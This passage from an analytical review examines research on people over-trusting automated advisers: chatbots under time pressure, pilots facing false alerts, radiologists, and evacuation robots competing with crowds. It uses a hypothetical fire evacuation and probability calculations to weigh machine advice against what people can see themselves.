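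The time limit mostly affected what people could do for themselves. Among participants who used the chatbot once or never, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0% under the limit. Under the same limit, those who used it at least twice were correct 71.3% of the time when the chatbot was right, about twice as often as the first group, and 12.1% of the time when it was wrong, about a third as often as the first group.

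Shaw and Nave also pooled all three studies and examined cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Participants followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Under the 30-second limit, they rejected it and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time. So about three-quarters of rejections led to a right answer overall, but fewer than a third did under the time limit.

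The paper reports that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88. This figure seems to compare following a wrong answer with rejecting it and solving the puzzle. If so, much of the increase comes from people who rejected the advice but still failed to solve the puzzle, because the share who followed it rose by only about four percentage points. Similarly, the visitor may rightly distrust the advice to go east and still not know whether the west stairwell is safe.

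In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6%. They relied on the chatbot more appropriately than the control group did, but still followed more than half of its wrong answers.

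The study combined money with feedback, so it can't show which helped. In Johnson's experiment with the invented disease, participants accepted more wrong advice when more money was at risk. That hints that feedback mattered more than money in the first study, but the tasks were very different. In a fire, the visitor has a strong incentive to be right, but she may get no feedback until she is in the stairwell.

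### Whether "cognitive surrender" adds anything

Shaw and Nave observed what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a particular task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. They say surrender can be rational, because deferring to a system that performs better can be the best choice.

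They also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which they say concerns specific errors of omission and commission. They describe surrender as a broader dependence in which the person stops deliberating and may come to see the machine's reasoning as her own.

Automation bias and surrender differ less than this suggests. Mosier's definition of automation bias covers the shortcut that replaces seeking and processing information, as well as the resulting errors. In the experiments, surrender meant consulting the chatbot when it was wrong and giving its answer, which is a commission error. The experiments did not observe anyone's thinking, so some of these participants may have read the justification carefully and found it convincing, and others may already have had the same tempting answer in mind.

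The newer term usefully draws attention to confidence. Someone can show automation bias while still having doubts, but a person who has surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense feels she has an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect in which AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The AI in those experiments was almost always wrong, so the effect could differ with a more reliable one.

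Losing doubt could matter a great deal in an emergency, because in Lindell and Perry's model uncertainty keeps people looking for information. A confident answer could end the visitor's search before she has looked at the east door. Automation bias is an adequate term for what she does next.

### Asking early or asking late

The visitor could ask the chatbot as soon as she smells smoke, or look around first and ask only if she is still unsure. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested a much slower version of this choice in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to play city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes. Some had a chatbot for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout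 and some not at all.

The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for mistakes such as invented facts. The table gives the average scores.

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

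People who had the chatbot from the start did best when they had 10 minutes and worst when they had 30. It is statistically clear that the effect of access depended on the time available, but the evidence for differences between individual groups is weaker. With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than the group that got it late, but not significantly better than the group without it. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay scores was significant.

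Late access to the chatbot seems to have been of little use to people in a hurry. In the 10-minute group that got it last, 38% said they could not use it effectively. This suggests that people who look first and ask later may get an answer when they have no time left to use it.

Early access to the chatbot also reduced recall. Among people with 30 minutes, those who had it throughout remembered the main points of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for those who never had it. Someone who asks a chatbot first may take in less of her surroundings. In a corridor during a fire, she could miss the position of an exit sign or not notice that a door is hot.

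The comparison with a fire is loose. Zhi and colleagues measured essay quality rather than deference, and 10 minutes is a long time for someone in a smoky building. They had also loaded all the documents into the chatbot, and in their own tests it never misrepresented the documents. A chatbot that has only what the visitor has typed has much less information to work with.

### How often the chatbot has to be right

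Study 1 by Shaw and Nave allows a rough estimate of when having a chatbot is worth it. Accuracy was 45.8% without the chatbot, 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If p is the chance that the chatbot is right, then:

accuracy with access = 71.0% × p + 31.5% × (1 − p)

Access breaks even when this equals 45.8%:

p = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36

Access to the chatbot helped on average if it was right more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment it was right about half the time, which gives an accuracy of about 51%. Participants were slightly better off with it, even though they followed four out of five of its wrong answers.

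The threshold is lower than it would be for someone who always asked the chatbot and always followed its answers. That person would be exactly as accurate as the chatbot, so it would have to be right 45.8% of the time. The lower figure suggests that participants were somewhat selective. They may have asked more often about puzzles they would have got wrong anyway, and they did reject some of the wrong answers.

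The same sum for the other two studies shows how far the threshold moves.

| Condition | Without chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 44% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 35% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

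For Study 2, the figures with the chatbot cover only people who used it at least twice, while the figures without it cover everyone, so those two rows are best compared with each other. The 30-second limit lowered the threshold from 44% to 35% because people did much worse alone. Reward and feedback raised it from 31% to 53% because people did better alone. Time pressure can therefore make a mediocre chatbot worth having by making people's own judgement worse.

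These figures don't transfer to a fire, for two main reasons. One is that every wrong answer to a puzzle costs the same. In a building, one mistake might mean a minute in a queue and another might mean walking into smoke. In Study 1, a right chatbot prevented about 25 errors per 100 puzzles and a wrong one caused about 14. If each error it caused were k times as costly as each error it prevented, the break-even point would be:

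p = 14.3k / (25.2 + 14.3k)

With k = 1, this gives the original 36%. If following bad advice is five times as harmful, the chatbot has to be right 74% of the time, and if it is ten times as harmful, 85%. That might be the case for a visitor who would otherwise have left safely, though slowly, with the crowd.

Wrong advice can also do much less harm than right advice does good. Suppose the visitor is at her desk and asks whether to leave. If the chatbot tells her to go, she loses a few minutes outside if it is wrong, but it may save her life if it is right. With k = 0.1, the threshold falls to about 5%. The same chatbot could therefore be good enough to consult about leaving but not nearly good enough for questions about stairwells.

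The other reason is that the puzzles were trick questions, built so that the obvious answer is wrong, and the chatbot's errors were those obvious answers. In a building fire, the obvious choice is often a good one, such as following a warden or a lit exit sign. Someone who would choose a safe exit nine times out of ten has little to gain from asking a chatbot and could lose a lot by following bad advice. Bad advice may also be easier to spot in a fire than in a puzzle, if it sends her towards visible smoke. But if the danger is behind a closed door or two floors down, she has even less to go on than the participants, who could check the arithmetic.

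The experimenters also decided at random when the chatbot would be wrong. A real chatbot is more likely to be wrong about some questions, such as which stairwell to use, than about others, so p should be its accuracy on the question she asks.

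## Why people stop checking an automated adviser

Time pressure is only part of why people follow wrong advice. Pilots, radiologists and students have acted on a machine's mistakes when they had no short deadline, sometimes with the correct information in front of them.

The usual explanation is that the machine is right many times in a row, so the person using it turns her attention to other things and makes fewer checks of her own. When the machine then makes a mistake, she doesn't catch it. Until that moment she has saved effort and lost nothing, so she has had no reason to think she was doing anything wrong.

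The visitor may have asked her chatbot for recipes, train times and help with letters for a year. If she found few mistakes, she probably stopped looking things up elsewhere. Her question in the corridor is the first she has asked it where a wrong answer could kill her.

### How attention moves away

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces complacency and automation bias to attention. Someone who finds a machine reliable may look at other sources of information less often, or look at them without taking in what they show. In their model, checking less has no bad consequences as long as the machine is right, so the person learns to check even less. If she notices a failure, she learns to check more.

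An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, supports the first two steps. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This lapse did not appear when monitoring the engines was their only task.

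Skitka's flight experiment, in which students often followed instructions that their own gauges contradicted, fits this account only partly. The aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time. The students' average estimate was lower, about 82%, yet they still failed to check it. Their errors may have had more to do with responsibility, because students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. But they said this after the task, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done.

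It is also unclear where the students' attention went. If they had moved it from the gauges to the steering, they should have steered better than the students without an aid. They did not steer significantly better, and they reported the same amount of effort. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and would have got 88 right by always following the aid.

Skitka gave a trade magazine several other explanations (Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics*, 2000). People like short cuts. They make less effort when they share a task, just as each member of a cheering crowd makes less noise than they would alone, and they may treat a computer as a partner who shares the work. They also tend to obey authority, and many assume that a computer knows more than they do. The magazine adds that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the machine.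 The visitor could easily feel the same in an unfamiliar building.

### When checking less is reasonable

Checking takes time and effort, so a person who rarely checks a very reliable machine may be behaving sensibly. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, made this point in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). He argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks as often as she should will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a person should check and then show that she checked less often.

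A simple rule gives a rough idea of how often that is. A check is worth making when:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check would reveal it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose the visitor needs two seconds to look at the east door, the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and a look would reveal 80% of its errors. Looking is worthwhile if the wrong stairwell would delay her by more than 25 seconds (2 / (0.1 × 0.8)), as it easily could in a fire. If the chatbot were wrong once in 10,000 times, looking would be worthwhile only if an error would delay her by nearly seven hours. Many warning lights are roughly that reliable, and few people would call a driver complacent for not testing hers every morning.

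The objection has some merit against Skitka's experiment, since she did not measure how much looking at the gauges worsened the students' steering. But students without the aid noticed nearly everything the aid missed, so those who had it could have looked at the gauges more often.

The objection mainly shows that a habit can be reasonable in one setting and dangerous in another. Not checking a recipe leads to a bad dinner at worst. If the visitor carries that habit into the corridor, an error is probably more likely and its consequences are certainly worse, while checking still takes two seconds. None of these experiments tested whether habits from everyday questions carry over to emergencies.

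### The false engine fire

*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment in which professional pilots flew a simulator through situations where they could make omission and commission errors. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials.

The best-known case was a false fire warning. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that an engine fire would show up on five indicators besides the main alert message. In flight, the message announced an engine fire when there was none.

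Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) recounts that pilots in these studies justified the shutdown by citing several indicators they "remembered" as confirming the fire, though none of those indicators had been present. Mosier and her colleagues called this "phantom memory". These false memories complicate the common explanation that the pilots never looked at the other indicators.

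The pilots reported signs that were not there. Mosier takes this as a sign that experience can work against pilots, who may see what they expect to see. On that reading, the pilots looked at the panel and the alert shaped what they saw. They may instead have filled in the missing signs later, when asked to explain themselves. The published accounts do not show which happened. In either case, a person's report that she checked is poor evidence that she did. To learn whether people in a fire looked at the door before following a chatbot, a researcher would have to record where they looked.

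Aviation Today reports that in a simulator study by other researchers, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. However, when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable in an experiment, it made no significant difference. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

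The pilots had more reason to trust their alert than the visitor has to trust a chatbot. The alert came from a system connected to the engines, and such systems are very rarely wrong, whereas a chatbot usually senses nothing in the building. Unlike the visitor, the pilots were trained to cross-check, but their check was harder than hers. Mosier points out that a modern cockpit gives pilots layers of data that mean different things in different modes, so they have to reason about whether the displays agree, and designers have often made the data they need hard to find. The visitor needs no such reasoning to recognize smoke under a door. Mosier also notes that smoke and sounds can be critical in diagnosing a fault in an advanced system.

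### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

Skitka tried to separate the two routes to a commission error by removing the need to check the instruments. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, and each time Skitka stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

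On average, people favoured neither the computer nor the other source, and when one was more reliable they usually followed it. If people discounted other evidence because a computer disagreed with it, they would have favoured the computer even here. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than seeing the readings and dismissing them.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the scenarios made weighing the evidence unusually easy. The students didn't have to steer and were told in writing how reliable each source was, whereas nobody tells the visitor how reliable smoke is as a sign of danger. The result shows that people can weigh a machine against other evidence when someone sets both out for them, but they may still discount what they see when they are busy. Phantom memory may be a sign that some pilots did something similar.

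Two further scenarios showed a different bias, towards action. In one, 69 students imagined driving home when the car's computer and its gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. In the other, 61 students imagined running a nuclear reactor with a similar conflict. In both, students tended to side with whichever source called for action, even when it was less reliable. Students in the driving scenario lost this tendency when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous neighbourhood. Those in the reactor scenario showed it most strongly when doing nothing might release radioactivity.

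This offers another explanation of the engine-fire result, because only the alert gave pilots a reason to act. Some may have shut the engine down because acting felt safer, regardless of what prompted them. The same preference would make people more likely to follow a chatbot that tells them to leave a building and less likely to follow one that tells them to stay. It matters less at the corridor door, where people would move whether they followed the chatbot or the crowd, and only the direction would differ.

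Telling people to check the aid did little to reduce their errors in another of Skitka's experiments. She tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs on the flight task. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The overall average was 3.25 of the six possible commission errors, and the label made no difference. Students whose training included an order to verify everything made 3.31 errors, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 made by those told only that they could verify. Students who learned about omission and commission errors in advance made fewer commission errors, with an average of 2.59, but they overlooked just as many of the events that the aid missed as the other students did.

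The label appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so students may soon have stopped noticing it. Many chatbots always display a warning that they can make mistakes, and users may stop noticing it for the same reason.

Adding a second person didn't help either, since pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The attention account would predict this, because the second student had been told to watch the instruments too but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The result suggests that the visitor gains little from a companion who is busy with something else, but it is weaker evidence about a companion who is looking down the corridor.

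When people notice a conflict, they often respond sensibly. Mosier describes a later study in which pilots who met contradictory information took longer to make a diagnosis, consulted more sources and double-checked more, although they searched less thoroughly when rushed. This again suggests that people go wrong earlier, before they notice any conflict.

### Experts and wrong suggestions

In a more recent study of experts, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

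The most experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell much further among less experienced radiologists, from about 80% to between 20% and 25%, so experience gave only partial protection.

The gap of 37 percentage points is between radiologists' results with right suggestions and their results with wrong ones, not their results with no suggestions. It therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If right suggestions helped at all, the harm alone is smaller than 37 points.

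*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment and other research on doctors who use AI, including a study in which readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer, which corresponds to an omission error. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as weaker than the evidence of benefit because it comes from single studies or from designs with important limits. The benefits can be large. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and cut the work of reading images by 44%.

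The closest medical evidence on chatbots is a randomized trial in which physicians received diagnostic advice, some of it faulty, from a large language model. Van Zyl (2026) reports in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that the physicians showed significant automation bias even with a leading model. Sánchez adds that the errors misled them despite their training in AI literacy. Evidently, knowing that language models make mistakes was not enough for them to recognize which answers to doubt.

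An earlier trial found nearly the opposite problem, with doctors relying too little on the model. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76% on written cases, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better by deferring to it. The two trials are compatible, since a doctor can ignore much right advice and still accept some that is wrong. Doctors in both trials had trouble telling right advice from wrong, which they need to do to rely on a model appropriately.

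Long use of an automated adviser may also weaken a person's ability to check it. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they started using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared the two periods without a control group, so some other change may explain the drop. If the effect is real, people who rely on a machine for long enough lose part of the skill they need to catch its errors. Someone who always navigates by phone might similarly be slower to find an exit without it, but this study can't show that.

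These doctors all had time to think and could look at the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants saw aerial images only briefly before judging whether each target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell substantially.

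The advice was random, so it contained no information that could justify any of those reversals. But participants could not know this, and they had little except a brief memory to check the advice against. They were in the position the visitor would have been in if she had glanced down the corridor once before the lights went out.

### How much the smoke should count

The visitor's problem at the east door is to combine the chatbot's advice with what she sees. Suppose the chatbot is right about routes 90% of the time. Before she looks, the odds are 9 to 1 that the east stairwell is safe. Suppose too that smoke is ten times likelier on a blocked route than on a safe one. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new odds:

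odds after seeing smoke = odds before × (chance of smoke on a safe route / chance of smoke on a blocked route)

= 9 × 1/10 = 0.9

Odds of 0.9 to 1 are a probability of 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%. After one look, a route that was very probably safe is slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe.

Counting people makes the result easier to see. Suppose the chatbot sends 1,000 visitors to a stairwell, and the route is safe for 900 of them and blocked for 100. If smoke is visible on one in 20 safe routes and on half of the blocked ones, 45 people on safe routes and 50 on blocked routes see smoke. Of those 95 people, 45 are on a safe route, which is again 47%.

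Automation bias amounts to skipping this step. The visitor hears "east", assumes a 90% chance that the route is safe, and goes without revising that estimate. She may not look at the door, which leaves her no new evidence. Or she may see the smoke and explain it away, perhaps as burnt toast from a kitchen. That treats smoke as equally likely on safe and blocked routes, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

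A 47% chance does not by itself mean the visitor should turn back. If all 95 people who see smoke turn back, 50 of them avoid a blocked stairwell and 45 give up a safe one. Turning back is an excellent choice when another exit is a minute away and probably clear, but a poor one if the only other route is more dangerous. She also has to consider the running crowd.

Seeing no smoke is also informative, though less so. Of the 905 people who see none, 855 are on a safe route, so their chance of being on one rises from 90% to about 94%. The other 50 walk towards a blocked stairwell even though they checked properly and saw no smoke.

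The answer depends heavily on both the strength of the warning sign and the chatbot's accuracy. A faint smell that is only three times as likely on a blocked route leaves odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, that the route is safe, and she might reasonably go on while staying alert. A hot door handle as well as smoke would make the route look worse, but she should not divide the odds by ten twice, because the same fire probably causes both. If the chatbot is right about stairwells only 60% of the time, the odds start at 1.5 to 1, and the same smoke cuts them to 0.15 to 1, a 13% chance that the route is safe.

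## Robot guides against crowds in simulated evacuations

The visitor at the corridor door has to weigh a machine's advice against what the crowd is doing as well as against the smoke. The experiments closest to her situation used robots, and most come from one group of engineers, first at Georgia Tech and later at Pennsylvania State University. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) explains why the group wants robots in large buildings. An exit sign can't change when a stairwell fills with smoke, and during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, loudspeaker announcements told people to go back to their desks. A robot could adapt, though one with an outdated map might lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

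The group first asked whether anyone would follow such a robot. After a test in a smoky corridor, they asked how to stop people from trusting one too much.

### The smoky corridor

Paul Robinette and his colleagues reported that test in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The volunteers, mostly students, did not know that the study involved an emergency. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each of them followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. In the main test, it went straight to the room for 13 of the 26 people, but for the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

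Each volunteer then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, while the experimenters filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood in the smoke, lit with red LEDs and pointing with its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in by was in another direction and was marked with exit signs.

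All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it go wrong a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 to refuse.

They then tried less reliable robots on 16 more people. Five people saw the robot stop on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Computerworld reported that all five still followed it in the emergency. Another five had an immobilised robot. For the last six, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way. Two of them obeyed, and Gizmodo reports that they squeezed past the furniture to get in. Two others stayed beside the robot.

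The remaining two seem to have been the only people in the study who neither followed a robot nor stayed with one. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report that 27 of 29 people followed or stood by a robot that had failed. This also implies that all five people with the immobilised robot did one or the other.

Combining the two responses hides the difference between standing beside a robot in a smoky corridor, which is also dangerous, and going where it points. Only two of the six people followed the robot's direction when it pointed to the dark room. People may be more willing to overlook a robot's bad record than a direction that looks wrong, though six people are too few to show this.

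It is also unclear whether the 26 people in the main test made a mistake. The back exit was real, and there was smoke in the corridor they had come in through, so trying another way out was sensible. The exit signs pointed a different way from the robot, but few participants noticed them, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Someone who missed the signs and had seen no detour had almost no reason to doubt the robot. The test therefore shows that people will readily follow a machine, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when they notice that the machine contradicts something else.

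The sample was also small. If 80% of people would follow a robot after seeing it make a mistake, all 13 participants would still follow it in about one experiment in 18. Because everyone followed the robot, the test could not show whether its mistake had made people less willing to do so.

### The same idea on a screen

People were much less forgiving in the team's virtual tests. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner sent online participants through two virtual mazes and let them choose before each one whether to use a robot guide. A bad robot either took about 90 seconds to reach the exit instead of 30 or stopped in a corner with no exit. Self-reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance.

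Wagner and colleagues add that how much robot use fell after one failure depended on the stakes. It dropped by 50% when participants read that they would survive only if they got out in time, and by 30% when a fast exit earned them a bonus of up to a dollar. Some people in the bonus version kept using a robot they no longer trusted because they thought it was better than no guide.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, describe an experiment that copies the corridor test more closely. A robot led each participant to a meeting room in a virtual office, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot guided them towards an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the 56 people whose robot had gone straight to the room, 71% followed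 it, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour.

In the smoky corridor, all 13 people followed a robot that had made much the same mistake. Trouble understanding the virtual robot probably doesn't explain the gap. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities Across Virtual, Remote and Physical Robot Presence*, found that people understood a robot's guidance about equally well on a screen and in person in all but one set of conditions.

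The exit sign may explain part of the difference between the online and corridor results. Online participants had the sign in plain view, while most people in the corridor overlooked it. Of the online participants who did not follow the robot, 85% went to the nearby marked exit.

The instructions also differed. Online participants read that they could take "ANY path" and that their pay did not depend on it. The volunteers in the corridor were not told this, and they had already followed the robot once because the experimenters asked them to. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers suggested some volunteers were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

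People also comply with robots when they don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when the robot seemed to be delivering food. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. These people were doing the robot a favour rather than choosing an escape route, but the study makes it less likely that the experimenters' presence fully explains why people followed the robot in the corridor.

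Robinette's team also suggested that the robot became an authority figure for people under pressure. Wagner and colleagues develop this idea, arguing that emergencies can make people passive and ready to accept instructions, so the volunteers may have fixed on the most obvious route and never considered another. If so, following the robot may not have involved trust, although 81% of participants said afterwards that doing so showed they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that many inferred their trust from what they had done.

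Many volunteers were not very frightened, which is a problem for this explanation. They gave the emergency low scores for realism. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. People followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, which politeness or habit could explain at least as well as stress.

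### Winning people back after a mistake

The virtual office experiment also tested whether a message could restore trust after the detour. In some conditions, a speech bubble above the robot showed an apology or a promise to do better. These messages had no significant effect when shown straight after the detour. When they were shown during the emergency, as participants were choosing an exit, participants followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had made no mistake. The message "This exit is closer" also worked at that point. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, which suggests that the words mattered and not just the attention the bubble drew to the robot.

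Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may be no next time, whereas a promise about "this time" concerns a choice the person is making now. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the late and early apologies did not differ significantly.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the analysis excluded the 29% of participants who failed a memory check on the message. Someone who remembers what a robot displayed during an emergency was probably watching it closely, and might have followed it without any message. The control groups had no message to remember, so this check excluded no one from them.

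The statement about the closer exit was also misleading, because the two exits were about equally far away. Participants accepted it without checking, and they could hardly have checked it with 30 seconds to get out.

### A robot against a running crowd

None of those tests included other evacuees. Nayyar and Wagner (2019) added a crowd in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, so theirs is the closest test of the visitor's choice between a machine and the people around her.

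Researchers recruited 480 people online and put 60 in each of eight conditions. Everyone followed a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. For half the participants, the robot took a roundabout route that included a figure of eight around an office. An alert then announced an emergency, and an on-screen timer began counting down from 40 seconds.

In half of the conditions, a single robot waited at the door and led the way towards an exit on the right. In the others, three robots stood along the route and pointed people from one to the next. A crowd of virtual people ran to the left in half of the conditions, and there was no crowd in the others. The two exits were equally far away, and participants could see neither without moving a considerable distance. The table shows how many participants followed the robots.

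| Robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Led the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Pointed the way, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Pointed the way, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

When the robots only pointed, between 87% and 90% of participants followed the crowd. But few participants followed the pointing robots even without a crowd, so the crowd does not fully explain the result. The second robot stood at the far end of a corridor, where a participant with 40 seconds to escape could easily have missed it.

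In Lu and colleagues' virtual metro station, about 85% of participants followed a uniformed staff member when 20 people were going the other way, compared with 45% for the best robot, which led without a mistake in a separate experiment. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the robot being a machine may not explain the whole gap.

A figure of 45% is not necessarily a failure. Nayyar and Wagner point out that crowds tend to head for the same exit and create deadly choke points, and that sending even some people elsewhere can prevent this. If two exits are equally safe, an evacuation planner would want about half the people to ignore the robot.

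The robot's mistake seems to have mattered more when there was a crowd. The detour reduced the share of people who followed the robot from 75% to 60% without a crowd, and from 45% to 12% with one. The difference between the two drops could be chance, with only 60 people in each condition, but there is good reason to expect it, because a poor guide is much less useful to someone who could follow a crowd instead.

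Bayes' rule makes the reason precise. Suppose that exactly one of two exits is safe. The robot picks the safe one with probability r, the crowd picks it with probability c, and their errors are unrelated. When they go different ways:

chance that the robot is right = r(1 − c) / (r(1 − c) + c(1 − r))

If the robot is right 90% of the time and the crowd 80% of the time, the robot is right in about 69% of their disagreements (0.18 / 0.26). If the robot is right only 60% of the time, it is right in about 27% of them (0.12 / 0.44), though it would still be a better guide than a coin toss if there were no crowd.

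The visitor could apply the same formula to her chatbot's advice. If everyone in the crowd is copying one person who picked a stairwell at random, c is 50% and the formula reduces to r, so she should judge the advice as if the corridor were empty.

Nayyar and Wagner's participants had little basis for estimating either number, and no visible danger in either direction to help them decide. Because both exits were usable, the participants' choices show how strongly a robot and a crowd attract people, but not how often people over-rely on a robot that is wrong.

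The simulated crowd may have drawn more people away from the robot than a hesitant crowd would have. Nayyar and Wagner (2023) acknowledge in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that real people are unlikely to run to an exit at a fixed speed, because most emergencies start with confusion and a search for information. To make simulations more realistic, the team has begun to model how evacuees move, using video of 14 people (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, 2023).

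### Giving people a reason

A chatbot can usually explain its directions, for example by saying why the east stairwell is the better choice. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested whether giving reasons helps a robot compete with a crowd. They used the hardest version of the task for a robot that leads the way, with an earlier detour and a crowd running in the opposite direction. This time the robot displayed one of four messages, each beginning "Excuse me, would you like to follow me".

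| Rest of the message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all (2019 participants) | 12% |
| No reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot?" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot?" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit?" | 44% |

The first reason in the table, "because I am a robot", is a placebic (empty) explanation, since anyone could see that the guide was a robot. The idea comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who found in 1978 that people complied more with a request when it came with a reason, even an empty one.

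The robot experiment gives little support for such an effect. The placebic explanation drew three percentage points more people than the request without a reason, and the difference from no message at all was not statistically significant either. These results fit the wording in the paper's conclusion, that uninformative messages may make people more likely to follow the robot, better than the unqualified claim in its abstract that they do.

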